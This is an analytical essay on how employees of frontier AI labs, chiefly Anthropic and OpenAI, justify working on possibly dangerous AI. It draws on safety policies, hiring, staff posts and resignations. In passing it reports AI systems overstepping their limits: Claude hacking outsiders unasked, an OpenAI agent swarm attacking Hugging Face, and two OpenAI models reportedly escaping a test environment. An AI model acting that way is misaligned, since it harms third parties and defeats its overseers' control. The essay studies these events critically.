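The agreements matter most for the prediction that people who leave describe their old beliefs as motivated. Someone who left OpenAI before May 2024 and said nothing may have been content or may have signed one, so her silence is very weak evidence of either. The agreements would also have made critics look rarer among former staff than they were, so comparing public criticism before and after May 2024 could exaggerate how much opinion had changed. The agreements are much weaker evidence about what current staff believed, since many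 may not have known the terms until they resigned.

### Reasons not to slow down alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company intends to take as its models become more powerful. Version 3 took effect in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

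Only the front-runner can have a significant lead, so if all five leading labs adopted this rule, at most one would ever have to pause. If the top two were a month apart, none would. Dropping the pledge may still have been sensible, since it is better for a company to openly withdraw a promise it knows it would break. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility, according to thezvi.

Calvin also complains that Anthropic was the first company to supplement its safety policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework", which contains nothing binding about models that a lab uses only internally. Amodei defends it the same way. So Anthropic has made at least two changes that a critic sees as a retreat and its chief executive sees as sensible. This is the kind of disagreement behind the prediction about weakened commitments, but it does not show that the rest of the staff agree with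 Amodei.

An even better test may come soon. Anthropic wrote in an amended prospectus filed on November 2 that it might "imminently" meet its policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and Rijo explains that meeting it could trigger extra safety rules. If Anthropic rewrites the definition shortly before meeting it, researchers could ask staff which version is stricter. If it keeps the definition and follows the extra rules, critics should count that in its favor.

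Anthropic gives both safety and commercial reasons for not slowing down alone. Its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives the safety reason, that less cautious developers might catch up. The prospectus adds a commercial reason. thezvi describes the company's core plan as "closing the loop", or using AI systems to build better AI systems, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Calvin attributes to Anthropic the remark that "you can't do safety from second place", which, taken literally, would mean that only the leading lab can do useful safety work.

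The safety and commercial arguments both favor going faster, so it is hard to tell which one persuades an employee. A lab could ask its staff whether they would still oppose slowing down if the only lab close behind were one they considered just as careful as their own. The safety reason for staying ahead would then disappear, but the commercial one would remain, so anyone who still opposed slowing down would need a justification other than safety. The answers would bear on the prediction that staff defend taking part by comparing their lab with others.

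Anthropic has large contracts with rivals that its staff may consider less careful. It has agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion for computing power from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which makes the competing Grok models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It has also committed about $121.3 billion to the cloud business of Google, which owns DeepMind. Some of that money could help both companies build their own models. Anthropic might answer that SpaceXAI and Google would easily find other customers for their chips. This is the replacement excuse again, though it may well be true. If distrust of rivals explains why staff accept the race, some of them should be uneasy about paying those rivals.

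Anthropic has promised about $895 billion for computing and other purchases, and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the amount due within 12 months at $69.8 billion. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate. A long pause would be expensive, but it would not ruin the company quickly. Its cash and short-term investments at the end of September, plus the proceeds from its offering, would cover the first year's payments about three times over. So an employee who says that Anthropic can't afford to stop is exaggerating, at least about a pause of a few months.

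On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace the training and release of AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe. In the message, which Hindustan Times reproduces, he does not mention needing a lead. Three weeks earlier, thezvi had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not pace itself alone. The promise and that conclusion are consistent if Amodei meant only that Anthropic would check each system thoroughly before releasing it, but they would conflict if a system were not ready and a rival were two months behind. Asking staff what the company would do in that case would show which commitment they think is real.

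### Hiring for the mission

Anthropic reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel about the company putting its mission before money. The question is reasonable, because a company that might have to delay a profitable model needs staff who wouldn't revolt if the share price fell.

The question is probably a weak filter, because any sensible candidate can guess the right answer. Suppose 60 of 100 candidates would really accept the sacrifice, and half of the other 40 falsely say they would. If Anthropic rejects only those who say no, 80 candidates pass, and the sincere share rises from 60 to 75 percent. People who dislike talk of missions may also not apply, which could have a larger effect than the interview.

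Preparing an answer might change what some candidates believe. Debaters in Schwardmann and colleagues' study moved towards a position after 15 minutes of preparing to argue for it. A candidate who spends an evening working out why the mission matters more than money may be somewhat more convinced of it by her first day, in which case what Ashforth and Anand call socialization would have begun before she had the job.

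The donation match may affect who joins Anthropic more than the interview does, because it makes the job worth more to people who care a great deal about a cause. A new employee who pledges $100,000 in shares directs $200,000 to charity. If many of these candidates already worry about AI, the match would raise the average estimate of risk among the staff while also attracting people who believe that working at Anthropic does good.

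This is relevant to the predictions about comparative justification and hiring. It also offers a way to separate the job's influence from selection. If the lab surveyed recruits on arrival, it could compare people who joined when the match was 3-for-1 with those who joined later. If the two groups arrived with the same views and then diverged, the difference would be harder to attribute to selection.

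### Two descriptions of the same intrusions

Anthropic told Congress that a misconfiguration best explained how Claude had come to hack outsiders, which fits the prediction about incidents. According to Hindustan Times, however, the company used the recent cybersecurity incidents in its prospectus to illustrate that AI systems acting autonomously can produce unintended results. Engineers can quickly fix a misconfigured test, but that would not remove the more general danger of autonomous systems behaving in unintended ways.

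Anthropic had walked back its claim to Congress by the time it published the prospectus, so it may have changed its mind. But it could also have written both documents without changing its mind, because the two audiences gave it different incentives. Members of Congress could regulate the company if the incidents alarmed them, while investors could sue it if they later found that it had downplayed the incidents.

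Amodei accepts that Anthropic could have handled the letter better and takes responsibility for it, but thezvi reads him as saying that a company that never made such mistakes would be too cautious. That is a fair general point, since checking every letter until no error remains would take too long. It also makes a misleading account of a safety incident seem like another ordinary process error.

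The letter is weak evidence about the engineers who investigated the intrusions, because lawyers and policy staff usually write to Congress. Anthropic's retreat from its first account is also ambiguous. Objections from its engineers would count against the prediction that staff read incidents as fixable errors, but if outside criticism forced the correction, most staff may have found the original letter reasonable. The engineers' incident reports from before the letter was drafted would be much better evidence of what they thought.

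## What current staff and executives say

Several current employees have publicly explained why they work at a company that they think might contribute to a catastrophe. Most of these posts and essays give one person's views, unlike a prospectus or a letter to Congress. Some of the arguments are better than critics tend to admit.

### Safety researchers who admit the danger

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to behave as people intend. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduces his reply to Jacob Coxon's resignation. He put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to solve that problem.

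Hubinger is worried about AI that may soon be able to improve itself, but according to GDN Online, he called the risk from existing models "low". An engineer could therefore agree with everything he wrote and still be too relaxed about this month's release.

Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on overseeing AI systems, posted a thread in a personal capacity. He says AI developers continue despite the risk because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing less responsible developers. He was probably not writing only to defend his employer, since he included commercial incentives.

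Marks gives a different reason for working at Anthropic himself. He hopes his safety research will make extinction less likely. This is easier to defend than the company's position, because it could be true even if Anthropic does more harm than good. His research only has to reduce the danger by more than his presence adds to it. His presence may add some danger, since safety research can also make a model easier to sell.

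Marks cites the summer's hacking incidents as examples of how AIs "frequently severely misbehave", rather than as simple errors of process, and points out that no one had asked for the attacks. He thinks current methods can nudge an AI towards better behavior but can't reliably align it. He says the plan, insofar as there is one, is for AIs to become good enough at alignment to train their successors better than people can train today's models.

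These posts are strong evidence that Anthropic's senior safety staff don't simply deny the hazards. They also weaken the idea that a safety team reassures everyone else just by existing, since the head of alignment research has said publicly that there is no plan. But people whose job is to look for dangers are the least likely to deny them. Most of Anthropic's staff do other work, and posts by two safety researchers can't show what those colleagues think.

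An employee who puts the danger above 10 percent has to explain why she carries on, whereas one who thinks it negligible may simply be mistaken. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies from Hubinger and Marks more shocking than the resignation.

### Do senior staff worry more?

Marks also writes that more senior employees are generally more concerned. If owning shares made people complacent about danger, we would expect senior employees to be less concerned, because they usually own the most. So if Marks is right, either shares have little effect on how safe staff believe their work is, or something else outweighs that effect.

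Senior staff may know more, because they see unreleased models and hear about more incidents. This explanation would be the most worrying for the public. They may also be freer to admit fear, while junior colleagues worry just as much but keep quiet.

Another possibility is that most of Anthropic's senior staff joined when it was a small company that attracted people who were already worried. Suppose, with invented numbers, that early recruits put the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent on average and recent recruits put it at 8 percent, whatever their rank. If early recruits hold 70 percent of senior jobs and 10 percent of junior ones, the average estimate will be 16.4 percent among senior staff and 9.2 percent among junior staff, even though promotion hasn't changed anyone's mind. A lab could check this by comparing senior and junior people who joined in the same month.

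### A philosopher joins Anthropic

In November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published an essay about leaving Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, to help Anthropic design Claude's character. He put the percentage chance that AI would destroy humanity's future in double digits and wrote that Anthropic might play an important part in that. He thought no lab had an adequate plan and no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

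He joined anyway. In his view, the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence do not justify the current risk, so the only good reason to build it is that someone else otherwise would. He thinks the best solution would be for everyone to stop until they know how to proceed safely, and he supports that. Until then, he doubts that one lab should quit alone, because some of the others intend to continue regardless. A careful lab can also do some useful work better than outsiders can, such as studying the most powerful models, publishing evidence of danger and showing that stricter practices are possible. He thinks these benefits outweigh Anthropic's contribution to the race, though he is less sure of this than he would like.

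Carlsmith adds that his own work could do good even if Anthropic as a whole does harm. This is a reasonable point, but it means that evidence of Anthropic being bad for the world would not by itself refute his case for joining. He acknowledges that people who work for a harmful organization should normally expect to add to the harm. He is also wary of any justification that depends on Anthropic doing the right thing at a crippling cost to its business.

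He accepts that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race on its own. When a reader asked what would justify that, another participant quoted an earlier answer by Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself. Karnofsky would want to stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If its intentions were unclear, his answer would depend on what a pause could accomplish politically. The evidence will probably be unclear in most cases, so people who want to continue will usually be able to say that a pause would achieve nothing.

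Carlsmith discusses his own incentives at length. He planned to accept shares in Anthropic, but to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see the shares lose value, and to stay in touch with people who hold other views. A reader objected that someone who helps to evaluate Claude should not stand to lose a fortune if the evaluation goes badly. Carlsmith replied that shares might bias his beliefs, and that even if they didn't, the best decision for a shareholder might not be the best one for the world. He decided to accept both risks for now, partly because he could donate the money and partly for ordinary reasons such as security and his family.

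Few people in his position have been so open about this. But the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiment also knew their role had biased them, and they still greatly underestimated the bias. He would have guarded against bias more reliably by turning down the shares than by thinking carefully about them.

It might not have helped much, though. Another Anthropic employee said in the same discussion that equity had hardly any influence on their decisions, and that they could not remember thinking about it when they argued for something that would cost the company money. A reader answered that people are not aware of everything that influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to take their word for it, but thought that other biases were much stronger, including those from friends and from a secure, high-status job. The experiments give this some support, since the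 agents on a fixed fee also took their client's side.

Carlsmith's case could also help test whether working at a lab lowers people's estimates of AI risk. He published detailed arguments about the risk for years before he joined Anthropic, so researchers know what he believed then. If his estimate falls over the next few years while people who started with similar views keep theirs, the job may be the cause. The comparison would not be conclusive, because he would also have seen evidence at Anthropic that the others had not.

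### Amodei's race to the top

Dario Amodei became more cautious in public during 2026. In January, Amodei (2026) described serious risks in *The Adolescence of Technology* but warned against "doomerism", which he defined as believing that doom is inevitable or thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi complained that Amodei was telling people to take the danger seriously but not too seriously, and thought he had essentially reaffirmed his commitment to racing because others would go ahead regardless.

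In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to slow down, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement), and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months, a swarm that was more capable and just as badly behaved could take over the whole internet. He wrote that every lab should act as if the incident had happened at that lab, and he did not use it to criticize OpenAI. This counts against the prediction that people at a lab will excuse its incidents as fixable errors, at least for the chief executive.

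Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. He argued that the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of powerful ones, so nobody could have made good use of the extra time. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. This view is convenient for him because it implies that slowing down would have been pointless while Anthropic was growing into a leading lab. It could still be correct, and evidence that safety researchers learned little from the 2023 models that still helps them today would support it.

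His change of view does not seem to be financially motivated. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while the evidence about the danger was becoming more worrying, so if money had been his main motive, he would probably have found reasons for calm. However, he called mainly for a coordinated slowdown, and a leading company loses little if all of its rivals slow down too. He wrote that it would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage.

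*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) gives Amodei's fullest defense of building AI at all. He argues that the odds of disaster depend on how people build AI, and rejects the idea that developing it is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. In his view, a careful company can therefore make the whole industry safer through what he calls a race to the top, in which other companies copy its safety methods and compete with it for staff who care about them. He says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

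He admits that this works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also accelerates the field. Suppose that Anthropic's example reduces the industry's risk by a fraction b, while its competition raises the risk by a fraction a. Anthropic makes the world safer only if

(1 − b)(1 + a) < 1.

If Anthropic's example cuts the risk by a fifth, its competition must raise the risk by less than a quarter for the company to lower risk overall. Nobody has measured either effect. Amodei's stories about recruits are evidence about the effect of Anthropic's example, while most critics talk about the effect of its competition, so both sides can be right about their own evidence and still disagree about Anthropic.

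Amodei still calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He also says that if Anthropic ever stopped believing it could be built safely, "we would stop". This limits how far Anthropic can justify its work by being more careful than other developers, because greater care is no justification if it makes no difference. But the people who would have to change their minds have the strongest reasons not to. Outsiders could check the promise more easily if Anthropic said which test results would make it stop.

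### What the slowdown cost

Amodei announced several measures along with the essay. Anthropic would delay its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (WPXI). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. More than 100 employees were moving to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

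Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones, and may lengthen the wait over time (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026)). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab needs ten weeks to build each model with the help of the previous one. A two-week wait raises that to 12 weeks, which slows the lab by a sixth. If AI later cuts the ten weeks to two, the same wait will halve the lab's pace. The rule therefore has little effect now but will slow the lab more as self-improvement speeds up.

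Such measures are evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would be less likely to take them. Suppose a sincere lab would announce a delay like this 60 percent of the time, and a lab that only wanted to look careful would do so 30 percent of the time. Someone who initially thought Anthropic equally likely to be either should then put the chance that it is sincere at 67 percent. If the delay were so expensive that an insincere lab would announce it only 5 percent of the time, the figure would be 92 percent.

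It is hard to say how much of a sacrifice this six-week pause was. Amodei argues that six weeks is substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a 12-week delay would have a year earlier. However, UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research is continuing, which will make up for some of the delay.

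Anthropic's shares also rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, so an employee with 10,000 shares gained about $146,000 on paper. The rise may have had other causes, but staff did not see the company's caution reduce their wealth.

The table takes four more of the costly choices from Amodei's October reply to Nathan Calvin and sets a less flattering motive beside each.

| What Anthropic did | What it cost | Why a less sincere company might do it too |
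|---|---|---|
| Blocked many biology questions | Annoyed biologists, and rivals advertised looser rules | Fear of blame for a biological attack |
| Supported SB 53, a California AI safety law | Political risk when regulation was unpopular | Rules it helped to shape may suit it better |
| Backed limits on chip exports to China | Trouble with business partners it depends on | Slows down its Chinese competitors |
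| Refused some military uses of Claude | A damaging dispute with the Pentagon | Public support |

The Pentagon dispute looks like the best evidence in the table. According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, the Defense Department had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by September. A company that wanted only to look responsible could have done so while losing less business. But the dispute was about how the military could use Claude, so it is weaker evidence of whether Anthropic would stop building a dangerous model.

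### What Calvin's list shows

Calvin's complaints include several signs that Anthropic was speeding up: a team designing its own chips, deals for $500 billion in computing power, and heavy spending on using AI for its own research, 26 percent of which Claude now "leads". In thezvi's summary, Amodei answers that these are ordinary business and began before he called for a slower pace.

This is a good answer for the chips and the computing deals. A company that believes it must stay at the front to influence the others would sign the same contracts as one that only wants to win, so we can't tell from the contracts which kind of company it is. It is a weaker answer for Claude's research, because Amodei wrote in September that AI companies should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". The 14-day wait applies to this, and Anthropic announced it only after Calvin's list.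 Whether Claude's share of the research keeps rising at the same rate in 2027 would show how much the wait matters.

Anthropic gave some members of Congress a draft AI law. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) cites a Politico report that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi suspects that Anthropic worried more about rules the government might enforce against it than about whether the government could enforce rules on everyone.

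There is a more charitable explanation for Anthropic's draft bill. Charlie Bullock, whom thezvi quotes, finds the bill weaker than a rival proposal in important ways. But he points out that even someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit the government's emergency powers, because a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse them. Anthropic had reason to worry about this after its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthony Cimino, who heads its federal affairs team, said the draft left out things the company would eventually like to see in law, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing were so new (thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

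By the end of November, Amodei was asking for a stricter law that would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. The first draft will look like a cautious start if Anthropic's lobbyists now ask Congress for this in a new one, but Calvin's complaint will be stronger than it was in October if they keep promoting the weaker version.

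### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave a similar warning the day before Coxon's post. He said that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI and that he expected developers to slow down voluntarily (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). Julie Steele, who works on safety at OpenAI, wrote in a personal capacity that the industry needed to slow down.

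Yet Nolan reports that OpenAI had begun training a model on August 28 that was significantly more powerful than its best public one. Pachocki may have expected the slowdown to come later, or to include everyone. His prediction is also a problem for anyone who relies on a race narrative, since it implies that rivals are willing to slow down voluntarily.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei that AI companies should pace their progress, and promised to let independent evaluators work inside OpenAI, as Amodei had proposed. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI could become. Such limits would not control how fast a lab reached them.

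These statements are hard to reconcile with Coxon's view that many people at OpenAI have not absorbed what is at stake, and with the LessWrong commenter's guess that most of its staff don't take extinction seriously. But all of these accounts could be right if Marks's observation about seniority applies to OpenAI too. The chief scientist might be very worried about the risk while a typical engineer rarely thinks about it.

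Statements from the other labs are less detailed. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expressed support for Amodei's September proposal, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he outlined no policy of his own. His short reply doesn't commit him to anything, and xAI had recently raised $20 billion to speed up its work.

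Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025 and one of the field's best-known skeptics, repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatened humanity's survival. Few current employees at the leading labs have argued this publicly under their own names. Some may well agree with him but see no reason to contradict their bosses, and journalists are more likely to report a warning than a lack of concern. Public statements therefore probably make lab staff look more worried than they are. This is consistent with Carlsmith's impression that he was substantially more worried about losing control of AI than the typical Anthropic leader or employee.

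Staff who think the danger is exaggerated are not necessarily deceiving themselves. Gary Marcus, a researcher who often criticizes AI companies, told Business Insider that he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI would kill everyone, though he takes cyberattacks and disinformation seriously. He doesn't have a job at a lab to justify, so people can evidently doubt that AI will kill everyone without that motive.

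### The July letter

In July 2026, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a test environment, employees of several labs signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Fortune (2026) reports more than 1,100 signers, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, while Nolan reports more than 1,300 and The Next Web roughly 1,400. Marks, who signed the letter, writes that many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down".

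The signers asked the government to slow everyone, which would remove their main justification for carrying on. Someone who used the race merely as an excuse would have little reason to want it to end, so the request suggests that many of them believe the race is real and dislike it. Their request also fits the prediction that staff defend their work by comparison.

But signing required little sacrifice. An employee with $2 million in shares might think that the letter has a 5 percent chance of success, and that success would reduce the value of her shares by a tenth. On average, the letter would then cost her $10,000. If each of 1,100 signatures contributed equally to its chances, hers would cost her about $9. She would also risk little at work if the company's founders had signed, and might even feel pressure to join them. Signing probably took more courage at a lab whose leaders had not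 signed, so the proportion of staff who signed at each company would be more informative than the total.

Most lab employees did not sign. Even if all 1,400 signers had worked at Anthropic, they would have been only about a quarter of its staff at the end of September. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed with the letter, never seen it, or preferred not to put their names on anything.

### The missing survey

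No published survey seems to compare a representative sample of frontier lab staff with other AI researchers on the risk of catastrophe. AI Impacts' 2022 survey polled machine learning researchers in general. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) mentions estimates of 10 percent, 20 percent and sometimes far higher, but people who volunteer a number in public are probably not typical of their colleagues. Axios' reporters also say they talked to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI over several months and found them increasingly "spooked". These conversations are better evidence than a few posts, but reporters do not choose their contacts at random, and worried people have more reason to call them.

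Anthropic let METR review internal data and interview employees, but METR's published estimate was of how fast the company was improving its models, not how likely employees thought a catastrophe was. Anthropic has evidently polled its staff about future scientific discoveries. It could add a question about catastrophe and publish the answers by job, seniority and date of joining, which would test Marks's claim about senior staff within a week or two.

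A good survey would also specify the outcome, the time period and whether to assume that governments step in. Otherwise, an answer of 10 percent could mean extinction within ten years or any disaster this century. The survey should also ask for the risk both as things stand and if the respondent's own lab closed, because a comparative justification depends on the difference between the two answers. An employee who answers 10 percent to both is estimating that her lab's existence doesn't change the risk.

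### Employers, the law and the audience

Carlsmith showed his essay to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it. He had agreed to get the company's approval for anything about his work there, but could write freely about other subjects as long as he made clear he spoke only for himself. He still expected informal pressure, and said he would see being unable to write what he wanted as a strong reason to leave. Others may censor themselves without any such agreement.

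Hubinger and Marks posted while Anthropic was preparing its stock-market listing, when companies usually want staff to be discreet. Critics say that frightening statements are hype meant to raise the labs' valuations and bring in rules that favor the biggest companies. But these posts also created a risk for Anthropic. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, responded that the offering must be paused until someone had investigated the claims. The listing went ahead, but if Hubinger and Marks had cared only about their shares, they would have been wiser to say nothing.

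Companies' official statements are usually more balanced. Asked about Coxon's warning, an Anthropic spokesperson said that AI would bring both enormous benefits and unprecedented risks, and that the company's models had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. That statement carries little legal risk, and it leaves open whether the safeguards are strong enough.

Executives also speak differently to their staff than they do in public. *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how Amodei used to share his thoughts openly with employees on Slack and trusted them to keep what he said confidential. In March 2026, someone leaked a memo in which he attacked OpenAI and called President Trump a petty dictator. He apologized and said that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". The apology may have been sincere, or he may have believed what he wrote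 and regretted that it leaked.

Employees who had read the memo as his real opinion then had to decide what to make of the apology. An executive who expects every internal message to leak will start to write for the public even when addressing his staff, so messages from before March are better evidence of what lab leaders privately believe.

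## What departing staff say about their former beliefs

Three people who have left AI labs say they used to justify the work to themselves with beliefs that didn't depend on AI being safe. Shaya Zarkesh thought the world was better off with Anthropic in the lead. Jacob Coxon worried about superintelligence but assumed that governments would slow its development if they had to. Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, believed she could help the company deal with problems before they arose.

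### How staying ahead came to seem altruistic

In the letter to his former colleagues, which he published in late November 2026 and updated on December 1, Zarkesh reconstructs the reasoning. If Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, then keeping it ahead does good, and any precaution that might lose it the lead has a moral downside as well as a commercial one. Zarkesh says he gradually became disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for decisions that risked Anthropic falling behind.

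An invented example shows how much this reasoning depends on an employee's opinion of the nearest rival. Suppose she thinks AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well if Anthropic stays ahead. A new precaution would raise that to 84 percent, but it would also create a 20 percent chance that OpenAI takes the lead. If she thinks AI would have a 60 percent chance of turning out well with OpenAI in front, the precaution lowers the overall chance to 79.2 percent, but if she puts OpenAI at 70 percent, it raises the overall chance to 81.2 percent. She should support the precaution only if she puts OpenAI above 64 percent.

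Nobody can measure these chances, so an employee who slightly underestimates OpenAI could sincerely oppose a precaution she should support. Still, if OpenAI really would handle the technology much worse, a careful company should sometimes refuse to slow down.

Besides the dropped commitment to pause, Zarkesh gives a more ordinary example of a safety policy abandoned because of competition. Anthropic decided to end zero data retention, which meant not storing what business customers send to its models, then reversed the decision. Storing this data presumably makes misuse easier to detect, but customers have good reasons to want privacy, so an employee could defend either choice without mentioning competitors.

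Zarkesh thinks altruism made it harder to face the possibility of doing harm. He writes that this possibility is "extraordinarily uncomfortable" for people whose identities are rooted in altruism, and that it deeply unsettled him too. If he is right, the staff who care most about the mission have the strongest motive to believe in it. An engineer who sees her work as just a job has less to lose by admitting that it may do harm, but also less reason to ask whether it does.

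He still credits Anthropic with more than its recent slowdown, including setting a useful example on safety and openness, doing valuable alignment research, working with politicians on regulation, and trying to make people aware of AI's dangers. He also believes that it selects for altruistic people and that Dario Amodei cares immensely about the world.

Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has sped up the race by advancing the frontier and by pressing OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement. He also thinks it has helped China catch up through distillation, in which developers train one model on the output of another, and that its hawkish views of China and of its competitors have held back cooperation. These effects are hard to compare, so a former colleague could accept all of this and still conclude that Anthropic does more good than harm.

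### An old quarrel with OpenAI

Anthropic's distrust of OpenAI goes back to its founders, who were departing staff. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), several former employees say the seven founders quit OpenAI because they felt its leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some add that personal conflicts between Amodei and Sam Altman played a role. The founders therefore had reason to think badly of OpenAI, and they may have passed that opinion on to recruits who had never worked there.

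Later departures suggest that this was more than a grudge. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had taken a back seat to products. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left the same spring, said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. Leike soon joined Anthropic, which gave him, too, a stake in how the two companies compare. Coxon, then at OpenAI, took note when members of its safety team left, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. He stayed at OpenAI for about two more years.

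The Chinese technology site IT之家, relaying a Business Insider story about the letter, reports that Zarkesh used to fear OpenAI because it seemed to take some risks too lightly and act a little carelessly. He now thinks he was also too prejudiced against Altman, but he has not concluded that his fear was baseless.

One former Anthropic employee noticed the conformity while he still worked there, and described the culture as a kind of hive mind. He did not realize then that distrust might be turning some of the company's most important potential partners into enemies.

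Some of this conformity may come from the company's leadership. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes The Washington Post as reporting that Amodei leads his staff with essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks. If employees take their view of rivals largely from him, their agreement is little evidence that the view is right.

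Zarkesh's views shifted further in the three months after he left, when he had hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs, people in AI safety and journalists. He concludes that his earlier reasoning was more motivated than he knew. But the evidence also changed in those months. Several labs publicly called for a slower pace, and OpenAI published figures that labs normally keep secret, so even an unbiased person might have come to think better of OpenAI. People can't easily observe what caused their own beliefs, whether they admit to bias or deny it.

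### Coxon at OpenAI and Anthropic

Coxon joined OpenAI in 2023 and specialized in pretraining. He told Hindustan Times that the period "felt like the warm-up to actual crunchtime", and that he had expected governments to coordinate if a slowdown became necessary. A friend argued that pretraining could be dangerous for the world and tried to talk him into other work, but he didn't switch.

He thought the danger was real, but he expected the dangerous part to come later and relied on someone else to prevent it. Many scientists at Los Alamos similarly put off the debate about using the bomb until after the test. His old belief was therefore not hazard denial, and it was not comparative justification either, because he did not need to think that OpenAI was better than its rivals.

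This kind of belief is comfortable because "not yet" can stay true for years. But people can see it fail if the critical period begins and governments have done nothing. Coxon told The Wall Street Journal that many of his colleagues had begun using words such as "crunchtime" and "endgame", according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. He feared that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

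Jacob Coxon had moved to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. A week before he resigned, he switched from training models to researching how to make them safer, but Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) reports that this did not relieve his "feeling of impending doom".

In his resignation posts, Coxon wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Yet according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, and that he did not believe it was currently cutting corners on safety. He expected the pressure to do so to come later, since even a careful company might accept greater risks to avoid falling behind.

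The two statements are consistent. According to Reporter.gr, Coxon found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere, but came to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down. He therefore still accepts the main premise of Anthropic's comparative justification, that it is more careful than its rival, but rejects the conclusion that this makes the work acceptable. Other staff could likewise be right that their lab is more careful and still be wrong that their work is acceptable. Of these critics, Coxon comes closest to still defending the lab he left.

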